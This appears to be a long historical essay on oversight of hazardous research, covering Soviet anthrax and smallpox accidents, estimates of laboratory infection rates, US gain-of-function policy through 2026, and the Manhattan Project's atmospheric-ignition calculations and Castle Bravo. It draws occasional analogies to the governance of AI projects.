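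He was able to take a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but local pathologists still had notes from 42 autopsies, and the notes showed that the victims had inhaled the germs. The team also used a government list of families due compensation, read the dates on gravestones and interviewed relatives about where each victim had been in early April. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, then put the evidence together:

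- They could map 66 patients. Sixty of them had lived, worked or attended classes in a strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.
- Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away.
- Five victims neither lived nor regularly worked in the strip, but had attended army reserve classes there. The classes began on Monday 2 April.
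- Airport records show that the wind blew along the line for most of that Monday. It rarely did so during the rest of April.
- The first people and animals fell ill two or three days later.

Tainted meat could not have produced this pattern, because where people buy meat does not depend on the direction of the wind. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped from Compound 19 on 2 April, and estimated that less than a gram had been enough to cause the outbreak. They confirmed 66 deaths. The National Security Archive gives "at least 68", and Tucker and Zilinskas give at least 85. The figure of 66 is the most reliable because the team checked names against autopsies, graves and interviews, although it may miss some deaths.

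Infection Control Today gives the usual explanation for the anthrax escape from Compound 19, a faulty or missing filter. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, Alibek writes that a technician removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe and left a note, but his supervisor did not copy the note into the logbook. The next shift saw nothing unusual in the log and started the machines. However, Alibek did not work at Compound 19, and he dates the mistake to the last Friday of March, three days before the wind blew in the right direction. His story may be true in outline, but it is second-hand, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the location and date of the release.

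### What secrecy hid, and from whom

The army did not warn Sverdlovsk's civilian authorities about the release. Hospital officials knew only to prepare for some kind of infectious disease, according to the newspaper Dawn. Bacteriologists identified anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the release, and by then at least 14 people had died. Guillemin, who led the interviews with families for Meselson's team, argues in *The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis* (2002) that secrecy can directly cause such delays.

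Much of the response was then misdirected because it followed the meat story. Officials burned meat at checkpoints and put up posters about sick animals, and police shot stray dogs. Medical teams gave antibiotics to victims' households, although many victims had breathed in the germs at work. At least eighteen patients worked at one ceramics factory, where their colleagues had breathed the same air. Some victims did not fall ill until May, so officials still had time to protect others. They did offer a vaccine more widely, and about 80 percent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible took at least one dose.

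The effect of secrecy at Aralsk is less clear. Doctors there took about six weeks to recognise smallpox, but doctors in Yugoslavia took roughly as long in 1972, when a pilgrim brought the disease home from Iraq. Any doctor may miss a disease that has been absent for years. A warning from the army would still have helped, and residents near a smallpox test had a strong claim to be warned.

Secrecy also kept information from people inside the programme. According to Zilinskas, the government classified germ weapons more tightly than nuclear weapons, and few members of the General Staff knew about them. Managers at one institute therefore had little chance to learn from an accident at another. If Burgasov's account is correct, Andropov's order kept them from learning anything from Aralsk. Even Boris Yeltsin, who was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, ordered an inquiry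 into the cause of the outbreak there when he was president of Russia in 1991. He said the following year that the KGB had admitted military work was responsible.

Foreign governments could not apply pressure over accidents they did not know about. Tucker and Zilinskas reviewed American intelligence assessments from the 1950s to the 1970s and found no firm evidence in them of an offensive Soviet programme. The United States apparently missed the Aralsk outbreak and learned of the smallpox work only in 1989, from Pasechnik. American officials suspected an accident at Sverdlovsk by 1980, but the Soviet government denied it for another decade.

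It is harder to show that secrecy caused later accidents. In 1988 Nikolai Ustinov, a scientist at a Biopreparat laboratory, pricked himself with a needle carrying Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, and died. A colleague caught the same virus about two years later but survived. Needle accidents also happen in laboratories that are not secret. At Fort Detrick, secrecy had encouraged containment because an outbreak could have exposed the work. Soviet officials had less reason to fear exposure, since they could seize hospital records and control the newspapers. Secrecy was probably most dangerous when officials could also hide the victims.

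### Estimating the rate of accidents

It seems odd that state programmes have had so many accidents without clearly causing a pandemic. Carl Shulman uses figures from American laboratories to address this puzzle in *What do historical statistics teach us about the accidental release of pandemic bioweapons?* (2020). One government institute recorded three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work with dangerous germs between 1982 and 2003, or about one a year for every 100 full-time workers. A separate set of high-containment laboratories recorded four infections in just under 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory each year.

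Shulman applied the rate per worker to the Soviet Union. If 10,000 scientists faced this risk for 20 years, they would have had about 2,000 infections, rising to about 10,000 if all of an assumed 50,000 staff faced it. His totals work out to between 100 and 500 infections a year.

Detrick recorded 456 infections, an average of 17 or 18 a year, which allows a rough check of Shulman's estimate. He judges that the Soviet programme was more than ten times as large as the American one, and ten times Detrick's rate would be about 175 infections a year, which is within his range. Deaths allow a weaker check. A historical survey that he cites found that 4.2 percent of 3,921 laboratory infections were fatal, and that rate would mean between 84 and 420 deaths in the Soviet programme. Alibek guessed at dozens, perhaps more than a hundred, but Shulman warns that Alibek's book may be unreliable.

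These infections caused no known pandemic because most of the germs could not cause one. Shulman found that only two of the agents the Soviet programme studied, influenza and smallpox, could spread widely between people in the Soviet Union of the 1980s. Some researchers suspect that the 1977 influenza pandemic began with an accident, but they have not tied it to a weapons programme. Staff were vaccinated against smallpox. The programme tried and failed to develop smallpox that could overcome the vaccine, and on this view the limits of 1980s biology were the world's main protection.

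Shulman then asks what would happen if a future programme succeeded. In models of an influenza accident, one infected worker has a 5 to 60 percent chance of starting a widespread outbreak. Such estimates usually start from historical records, according to the science magazine Undark. In the version Shulman cites, analysts multiply the chance of an infection by the chance that it spreads. He concludes that a large secret programme working on pandemic weapons would probably release one within a few decades, and that accidents would be a greater danger than deliberate use.

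Shulman's weakest assumption is that the accident rate would stay about the same as the germs became more dangerous. Staff with no vaccine and no cure would have reason to be more careful, and a government might keep the work small and remote. He replies that civilian laboratories studying more transmissible viruses have not raised their safety standards in proportion to the danger. Ustinov's case in the Soviet programme gives him some support, since the virus Ustinov was working with had no vaccine.

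Greater care might not be enough to prevent escapes. Between 100 and 500 infections a year, each with a 5 to 60 percent chance of spreading, would mean between 5 and 300 escapes a year. If extra care cut this a hundredfold, the range would still run from one escape in 20 years to three a year. This arithmetic exaggerates the danger, because not everyone in such a programme would handle the pandemic agent, but it shows why Shulman's conclusion does not depend on the old accident rate holding exactly. *Forecasting accidentally caused pandemics* presents a model in which accidental pandemics are almost certainly rarer over the next decade than pandemics from animals. This is compatible with Shulman's conclusion, which applies only if a state builds such a programme.

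### Precautions without outside control

Soviet planners knew about the hazards before the accidents of the 1970s. In 1937 Abram Berlin, the deputy director of a military institute, unknowingly carried plague to Moscow, where he and two people he had infected died. The government moved the institute to an island. It later tested weapons on Vozrozhdeniye Island, where the mainland was about 125 kilometres away in the direction the wind usually blew, and kept ships away.

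The Soviet Union took these precautions even though they cost money and were inconvenient. But it also produced anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a large city, with about 15,000 people living in Compound 19 and the army base next to it. After the accident, the government closed the production plant and moved the work to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, which protected Sverdlovsk but allowed the weapons programme to continue.

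Nobody independent of the programme could stop it, and there was little separation between the people who ran the work and those who protected the public. Burgasov, for example, was a health official who publicly defended the tainted-meat story, and he had also been a deputy head of the military's biological defence effort.

The programme had some civilian benefits. Its scientists developed an anthrax vaccine for livestock, and recorded deaths of farm animals from anthrax fell from 30,500 in 1947 to 3,500 in 1960. There is no similar evidence that its safety lessons reached other technologies. Soviet officials also withheld information after the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986, which suggests that concealment was common across the government. A secret AI project could face the same problem, because a state can have decades of experience with a dangerous technology and still keep that experience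 from the people who need it.

### Russia's compliance today

Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had violated the treaty, and he ordered it to end. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that year to exchange visits. Foreign inspectors saw several Biopreparat sites, but Russia never opened its military institutes to them, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. Zilinskas reports that senior officials under Vladimir Putin have again claimed that the Soviet programme was purely defensive, and that Putin has spoken of developing weapons based on genetics. This is a reason for suspicion, but not proof that a new programme exists.

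The US State Department went further in its April 2025 compliance report, which assessed that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating the convention. The public version contains little of the evidence behind this judgement. Russia denies the charge and accuses the United States of military biological work in Ukraine, which the United States denies. In November 2022 Russia asked the UN Security Council to investigate its accusation. Only China voted with it, and the proposal failed.

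## Government oversight of dangerous pathogen research

The United States kept studying dangerous pathogens after it gave up biological weapons, to protect its troops and the public. Unlike the Soviet Union, it eventually did this research under published rules that outsiders could read and criticize. Officials wrote most of those rules after 2001, usually soon after an attack, an accident or an alarming experiment.

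### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher, who later received a $5.8 million settlement from the government. It then turned to Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and in 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that he had acted alone.

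Laboratory evidence pointed to a flask in Ivins's care. Some of the spores in the letters grew into odd-looking colonies, and scientists linked their appearance to four mutations. The FBI tested about a thousand samples of the same strain from other laboratories and found all four mutations in only eight. Investigators concluded that all eight came from that flask.

A National Research Council committee reported in 2011 that these results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, partly because the same mutations might have arisen in another culture. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) criticised the FBI's statistics in 2014. More than a hundred people had access to the flask, so the case against Ivins himself depended on circumstantial evidence, such as the late hours he spent alone in the laboratory before the letters went out. Some colleagues doubted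 that he could have dried so many spores unnoticed.

These doubts are more about whether the FBI named the right man than about where the anthrax came from. The letters contained the Ames strain, which American defence laboratories and a fairly small number of partners used to test vaccines. The anthrax therefore probably came from the biodefence effort, even if the FBI was wrong about who sent it.

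Congress responded by requiring laboratories to register before holding certain germs and toxins, known as select agents, and requiring the FBI to check their staff. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture inspect these laboratories and can suspend their registration. But the government spent billions of dollars on new biodefence research, which gave many more people access to the germs. Background checks offer limited protection against a trusted employee with no criminal record, which is what the FBI believed Ivins to be.

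### Bird flu in ferrets

The letters also made officials worry that published research might help an attacker. In 2004 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel, to advise on such research. The panel's hardest case came in 2011 and involved two experiments on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed about half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person.

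Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered a bird-flu virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin reached a similar result by combining a mutated bird-flu gene with genes from the 2009 pandemic strain. Flu spreads among ferrets much as it does among people. The ferrets that caught the altered viruses through the air survived, so the experiments did not show that a strain could spread easily and remain as deadly as the original.

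The National Institutes of Health (NIH), part of HHS and the world's largest public funder of medical research, had supported both experiments. The advisory board first recommended that journals leave out the exact mutations, then reversed itself and backed publication with revisions, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped this work for about a year, until January 2013, while governments considered what to do. In March 2012, during this pause, the White House issued its first policy on dual-use biology, directing agencies to look for seven kinds of risky experiment on 15 listed germs and toxins.

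The board could only advise, and it saw the experiments after the scientists had finished them. David Relman, a microbiologist who served on it and opposed full publication, argued that someone should ask at the earliest stage whether such research should be done at all.

### Laboratory lapses and the 2014 pause

In June 2014, poor safety practice at the CDC exposed its staff to anthrax. In July, the public learned that the CDC had accidentally sent H5N1 to another government laboratory, and that old smallpox samples had been sitting in a cardboard box on NIH's campus. The CDC suspended shipments of its most hazardous material, and GAO called for national standards for high-containment laboratories, as Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reported. The lapses made it harder to argue that a top laboratory would never let an altered virus escape, although none of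 them involved one.

In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 18 projects, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). NIH's director, Francis Collins, later put the total at 21 and said exceptions had allowed ten to continue.

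The pause did not cover the Army's anthrax work. Dugway Proving Ground treated anthrax spores with gamma radiation to kill them, then sent them to other laboratories for developing and testing detectors. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from one of these samples. Pentagon investigators then found that Dugway had shipped live spores for about a decade. Nearly 200 laboratories had received them, including those that got samples second-hand. More than half of the Dugway batches the investigators tested still contained live spores.

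The radiation had not killed every spore, and Dugway had tested too little of each batch to detect a few survivors. The rules on select agents exempted dead spores, so the packages travelled without the precautions for live ones, but investigators found no infections. The Army learned of the failure from a customer, although it had known how to handle anthrax since the 1940s.

NIH's reading of the funding pause let some disputed research continue. In 2016 its staff considered coronavirus experiments by EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that passed some of its grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Grant managers flagged the experiments, then they and an NIH committee decided the pause did not apply, according to emails published by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. Ralph Baric, a virologist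 on the project, has suggested this was because the virus could already use human receptors, so making it more transmissible did not count as a new function. Whether the pause applied thus depended heavily on how the funder interpreted a definition. None of this shows that the grant caused COVID-19, whose origin remains disputed.

### Four projects in seven years

HHS ended the pause in December 2017 with a review framework called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). NIH or another HHS funder first decided whether a proposal was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. If so, it referred the proposal to a committee drawn from across the department. The committee considered whether the science was sound, whether the possible benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would work. It could recommend changes,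 but the funder made the final decision.

HHS's *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework* did not cover pathogens found in nature, however dangerous. It also exempted disease surveillance and the production of vaccine strains.

HHS says four projects reached the committee, and *The New Atlantis* traces three of them. Two, Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, had begun before the pause and received permission to resume. The public learned of their approval from a 2019 report in *Science*. The committee approved the third with modifications, but the money went to alternative approaches. *The New Atlantis* found no sign that the committee had rejected any proposal outright.

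Four is far fewer than the 18 projects the pause initially affected. Scientists may have proposed little such work, or funders may have referred too little of it for review. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) gives some support to the second explanation. It found that officials could interpret "reasonably anticipated" differently, so HHS could not be sure it was reviewing every proposal it should. GAO asked for a clearer standard.

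### The 2024 policy and its replacement

In May 2024 the White House announced a broader oversight system, to take effect a year later. It covered two categories: dual-use research, and research that could increase a pathogen's pandemic potential. NIH said the system merged the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017. Scientists would assess their own projects, their institutions would check the assessments, and the funding department would also review projects in the riskier category. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (Science, 2024) reported that the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal.

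On 5 May 2025, the day before the new system was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was in place. NIH stopped accepting applications for such work and then suspended dozens of existing studies.

The administration missed its own deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist and critic of gain-of-function research who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

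The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), carries the date 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful or transmissible, helping it evade vaccines or drugs, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. Work that only might have such a result can still receive money after four steps:

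1. The lead scientist declares in writing whether the proposal might fall under the ban.
2. A panel at the scientist's institution, with at least five members, helps to assess the risks and to plan changes that keep the experiment away from a banned result.
3. A single government-wide review body examines the proposal and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
4. The funding agency decides.

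The review body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is outside the ban. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

Only part of this system was working in late 2026. Agencies had until mid-October to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that flagged projects would stay suspended until both were in place. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still showed those projects as paused and advised institutions to watch for guidance. The new policy had formally replaced the 2024 one, but in practice flagged projects remained under the 2025 freeze. The separate laws on select agents stayed in force throughout.

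### When the funder is also the judge

Under the 2017 framework, NIH had to decide whether a project it had already judged to be good science was dangerous enough to need outside review. A referral would delay the project and might imply that earlier grants had been a mistake. Even honest officials could give the project the benefit of the doubt. Collins and Anthony Fauci, whose institute within NIH had funded the ferret experiments, supported publishing them in full.

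The funder has much of the expertise, and an outside regulator might block useful work it did not understand. Congress faced a similar choice with nuclear power. In 1974 it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry. The molecular biologist Alina Chan wants an independent regulator for pathogen research too. In an August 2026 essay quoted by The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*, she called for rules enforced by someone other than researchers and "the agencies paying for it".

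The 2026 policy makes the review of risky projects partly independent. The new review body must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and a risky project cannot receive funding until the body has considered it. But the funding agencies set up the body, officials may sit on it, and its verdict is only a recommendation.

Classified research is harder to assess. The 2017 framework covered only research funded by HHS, so it did not apply to an Army or CIA project with its own budget. The new policy applies to every federal agency that conducts or pays for such research and has no general exemption for secret work. However, department heads can ask for a faster review, within 30 days, if a project is "critical to national security", and the body's public reports leave out information that could compromise security. The faster review does not lift the ban, but outsiders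 could not easily tell whether officials had interpreted the ban leniently for a secret project.

Privately funded research is largely exempt from the policy. An institution that takes any federal money for biology must look for such work in its own laboratories and report it each year, but the ban applies only to federal funds. The government only advises companies that take no federal money to consider similar checks. According to the policy, a complete ban would require a new law. In 2022 Boston University, which had combined parts of two coronavirus strains, said it had not needed to tell NIH, partly because it had paid for the experiments itself.

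### The dispute over benefits and risks

Many virologists argue that the best way to learn which viruses might cause a pandemic is to find out which mutations would make them spread. Surveillance laboratories can then look for those mutations in samples from birds, cattle or people, and vaccine makers can prepare earlier. Arturo Casadevall and two colleagues argued in 2014 that such experiments also improve scientists' understanding of nature, and that nobody can measure this benefit in advance.

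Virologists also complain that broad rules restrict safe work. The American Society for Microbiology supports oversight but says the 2026 policy defines its categories so broadly that it will weaken the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Some supporters of regulation also worry about the wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

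Critics' main objection is that a pandemic that starts in a laboratory would endanger people who, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, had no chance to refuse the risk. Lipsitch and two colleagues therefore proposed in 2015 that funders adopt a test from research on human subjects, under which an experiment should promise results that benefit society and that no other method can provide. Safer methods often exist, such as using weakened viruses or studying a single viral protein. Critics also doubt that a mutation found in one strain reliably predicts how another will behave.

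The two sides' estimates of the danger differ greatly. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby combined the infection rate per laboratory and the chance of spread that Shulman also used, and estimated roughly a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory works on such a virus. For ten laboratories over ten years, the total risk would be about 1 to 10 percent.

Fouchier replied that the average laboratory was the wrong comparison. His staff worked in a purpose-built facility, had vaccines and antiviral drugs, and would be quarantined after an accident. He calculated that his laboratory would cause onward spread less than once in 33 billion years. At a 2015 workshop, he responded to Lipsitch's figures by saying he preferred "no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense".

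Fouchier is right that a well-run laboratory should be safer than average. But his estimate assumes that several safeguards fail independently, and the accidents of 2014 and 2015 give reason to doubt this. At Dugway, several precautions failed at once because staff wrongly believed the spores were dead. Lipsitch's range is also uncertain, because it relies on only four recorded infections, but it leaves more room for unforeseen failures.

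There seems to be too little evidence of practical benefits to justify either the risk or the money. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but that experts did not broadly agree on how far it had directly produced practical results. In *Headwinds and harm*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson asks defenders for one case in which dangerous pathogen research helped to develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. That standard is demanding for basic science, which often takes decades to produce practical uses, but it is fairer for experiments whose supporters justify the danger by promising protection from the next pandemic.

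### Who saw the danger and who could stop the work

Early warnings about this research came largely from scientists outside the offices that approved the grants. In 1974, they called a voluntary halt to some genetic engineering before it had harmed anyone. In 2004, a National Academies committee described seven kinds of worrying experiment. Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of them reappear in the 2026 ban. Yet years after the committee's warning, NIH funded the ferret experiments without a special review.

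The government accepted delay when it held back some research for three years after 2014 and stopped it again in 2025. Both pauses were precautions against a pandemic, but officials imposed the first only after lesser accidents and the second only after a pandemic that many people blamed on a laboratory. The pauses also required fairly little sacrifice, because no ministry or army depended on the results and most virology could continue. Governments see much more to gain from AI, so this record may not predict how they will act on it.

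The select agent laws provide the best example of outside control. In July 2019 the CDC ordered the Army's leading biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick, to stop work with select agents after inspectors found problems with its waste-water treatment and safety procedures. The laboratory then spent months without full permission to operate. The CDC could do this because a law gave it power over registration, whoever was paying for the research. But its inspectors judge how safely a laboratory works and do not decide whether an experiment is worth doing.

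Safety practices have spread well within biology, first from Fort Detrick to civilian laboratories. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the agency's genetic engineering rules with a policy for all biohazards. There is much less evidence that safety practices have spread to other technologies. The 2026 ban exempts purely computational biology unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. It directs the White House science office to convene a group to monitor how AI is used in the life sciences, but does not extend the declarations, audits or review body to AI developers.

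## Safety calculations before nuclear tests

In pathogen research, American officials mostly tightened the rules after something had gone wrong. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb faced a possible accident that would have killed everyone, so they tried to calculate beforehand whether it could happen. Their calculation was correct, but in 1954 physicists from the same laboratory, Los Alamos in New Mexico, underestimated the power of a new hydrogen bomb by a factor of two and a half, and there were inhabited islands downwind.

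### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, already hoped to use the bomb's heat to set off a much larger hydrogen bomb, and he asked whether it might also ignite the air. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to become director of Los Alamos, was alarmed enough to take a train east to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, later the head of theory at Los Alamos, did a first calculation and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

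Teller was worried about fusion, in which two light nuclei join and release energy. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires an extremely hot gas. Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that fuse can release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), about two million times the energy from burning one molecule of natural gas.

A fire spreads only if the burning part heats the next part to ignition before the heat escapes. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains why this is hard in air. The hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which emit it as X-rays. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating the air nearby. The physicists therefore had to compare how fast fusion would release energy with how fast radiation would carry it away. If the loss is larger at every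 temperature, the reaction dies out however hot it starts.

### The safety factor

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. They called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the "safety factor", so any value above one meant the reaction would die out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they chose assumptions that overstated the danger. They assumed that nuclei would fuse whenever they came close enough to touch, that each fusion would release the full 17.7 MeV, and that all this energy would stay where it was released.

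Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. But the safety factor shrank as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

A margin of 1.6 is small when the whole planet is at risk, but the three physicists also argued that no bomb could make enough air that hot. To keep the reaction's energy from escaping at once, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius. By their figures, this would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material. The first atomic bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a ball of air that large, the X-rays would also collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry away even more energy.

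The historian Alex Wellerstein points out on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that few people who repeat the story have read the report to its end, where the three physicists conceded a "distant possibility" that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself. They added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. They called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

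LA-602 is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, so it is not enough by itself to establish what the physicists knew when they fired the bomb. Bethe said that Konopinski's calculations had settled the question before Trinity. Wellerstein has seen references to an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, but not the report. The earlier reasoning was probably similar to that in LA-602. In October 1945, Teller told a colleague that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts at Trinity. Wellerstein suspects that Teller was playing up the old doubt to make his new project look safe.

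Experiments came later still, in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. A history from Y-12, the weapons plant that housed the work, describes the young physicist Alexander Zucker as "charged with a tremendous decision" about the fate of the atmosphere, but Zucker recalled that, for security reasons, nobody told him directly why anyone wanted the data. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Zucker and his colleagues found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller's group had assumed.

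Wiescher and Langanke argue that without measurements of the nitrogen reaction, nobody could have called igniting the atmosphere impossible in 1945. Bethe always insisted that it was impossible. The disagreement is mostly about whether the reaction could be any faster than if nuclei reacted every time they touched. Physicists had good reason to believe it could not, in which case measurements could only have shown a larger margin of safety. The case against ignition was therefore already strong in 1945, although it rested on theory that nobody had tested on nitrogen.

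### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Writers have quoted the three-in-a-million figure ever since as the risk the bomb's makers were prepared to take.

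It is very unlikely that anyone calculated such a number. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) found nothing in LA-602 from which a probability could be derived. LA-602 compares two rates of energy flow and does not estimate how likely the comparison is to be wrong. Reports of the number also differ, and Horgan gives it as one in three million, about nine times smaller.

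It is harder to decide whether Compton said this. Kent thinks he did, because Compton never corrected an article that made him look willing to gamble with the human race, although he died only three years after it appeared. Nautilus casts doubt on the interview because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

Bethe rejected the story for the rest of his life, though he changed his mind about whom to blame. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 1991 he told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations and had kept worrying. In 2000, in a reply that reached Kent through another physicist, he suggested that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too large. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but Bethe did not change his view of the physics, and said that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities".

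If Compton did set this threshold, it was lenient. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Kent compares such risks with British rules on nuclear waste, under which efforts to reduce a risk may stop once the yearly chance of killing a handful of people falls to one in a million. He argues that applying those rules consistently to everyone on Earth would require a yearly risk below about one in a million billion.

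Compton had an extraordinary reason for tolerating more, since he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Germany surrendered two months before Trinity.

### Who checked the work

The people who checked the calculation all worked for the project. Bethe reviewed Teller's idea, and Teller then helped to write the report that dismissed it. According to the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation, the bomb programme also employed the physicist Gregory Breit to check for a runaway reaction.

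This review was better than none. The participants were among the few people in the world able to do the work, and they argued freely with one another. But it did not reassure everyone. James Conant, one of the government's most senior scientists, watched the Trinity test and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire, a possibility people near him had been joking about a few minutes earlier.

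Almost nobody outside the project knew about this risk, so nobody outside it could have stopped the test because of it. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote that he had found no evidence that the scientists told civilian leaders about the question. Congress heard of it after the war when, according to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". That was more cautious than his later statements.

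Germany's leaders heard a garbled account of the danger. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could continue without end and getting no clear answer. Speer passed the idea on to Hitler, who was not pleased. The Germans gave up on a wartime bomb for other reasons, mainly their scientists' doubts that they could finish one in time.

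Outside criticism later had some effect. In March 1946 the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman objected to a planned underwater test. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics but called the case for taking even a slight risk "exceedingly weak". His letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project. Wellerstein found no sign that it changed the test, though he wonders whether it prompted LA-602. In 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley demanded a new calculation on modern computers. Bethe and others scorned his article, but in 1979 two weapons scientists published a new calculation. They found that igniting even an ocean with twenty times the real share of heavy hydrogen would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

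### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, the equivalent of 6 million tonnes of TNT, but the actual yield was about 15 megatons.

The usual explanation concerns the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen). About 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, it produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. The designers supposedly treated the rest, lithium-7, as almost inert. But a fast enough neutron can break up lithium-7, which also produces tritium and releases another neutron. The extra tritium would feed more fusion, and the extra neutrons would split more of the uranium around the fuel.

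Bates and Chadwick (2024) call this explanation false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. The lithium-7 reaction is real, so they must be disputing the claim that the designers failed to account for it properly. Much of the design is still secret, so outsiders cannot settle the question from public records. The dispute makes Bravo a weaker example of a single forgotten reaction, but the yield forecast was still wrong. Forecasts for two later bombs in the same series were also far off. Romeo yielded 11 megatons against a forecast of about 4, and Koon yielded about a tenth of the one megaton its designers expected.

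The explosion threw up pulverised coral mixed with radioactive debris, which the wind carried east over Rongelap and other inhabited atolls. The fallout reached more than 230 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen. Children on Rongelap played in the white powder. Many islanders suffered vomiting, skin burns and hair loss, and thyroid disease later became common among them. The military evacuated the Americans the day after the test and the people of Rongelap a day later.

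The unexpected yield made the fallout worse but does not fully explain the harm. Officials had evacuated Rongelap before much smaller tests in 1946 but did not do so in 1954, and commanders went ahead with the test even though the last weather briefings had described the winds as less favourable. In those winds, a bomb with the predicted yield would probably still have contaminated Rongelap.

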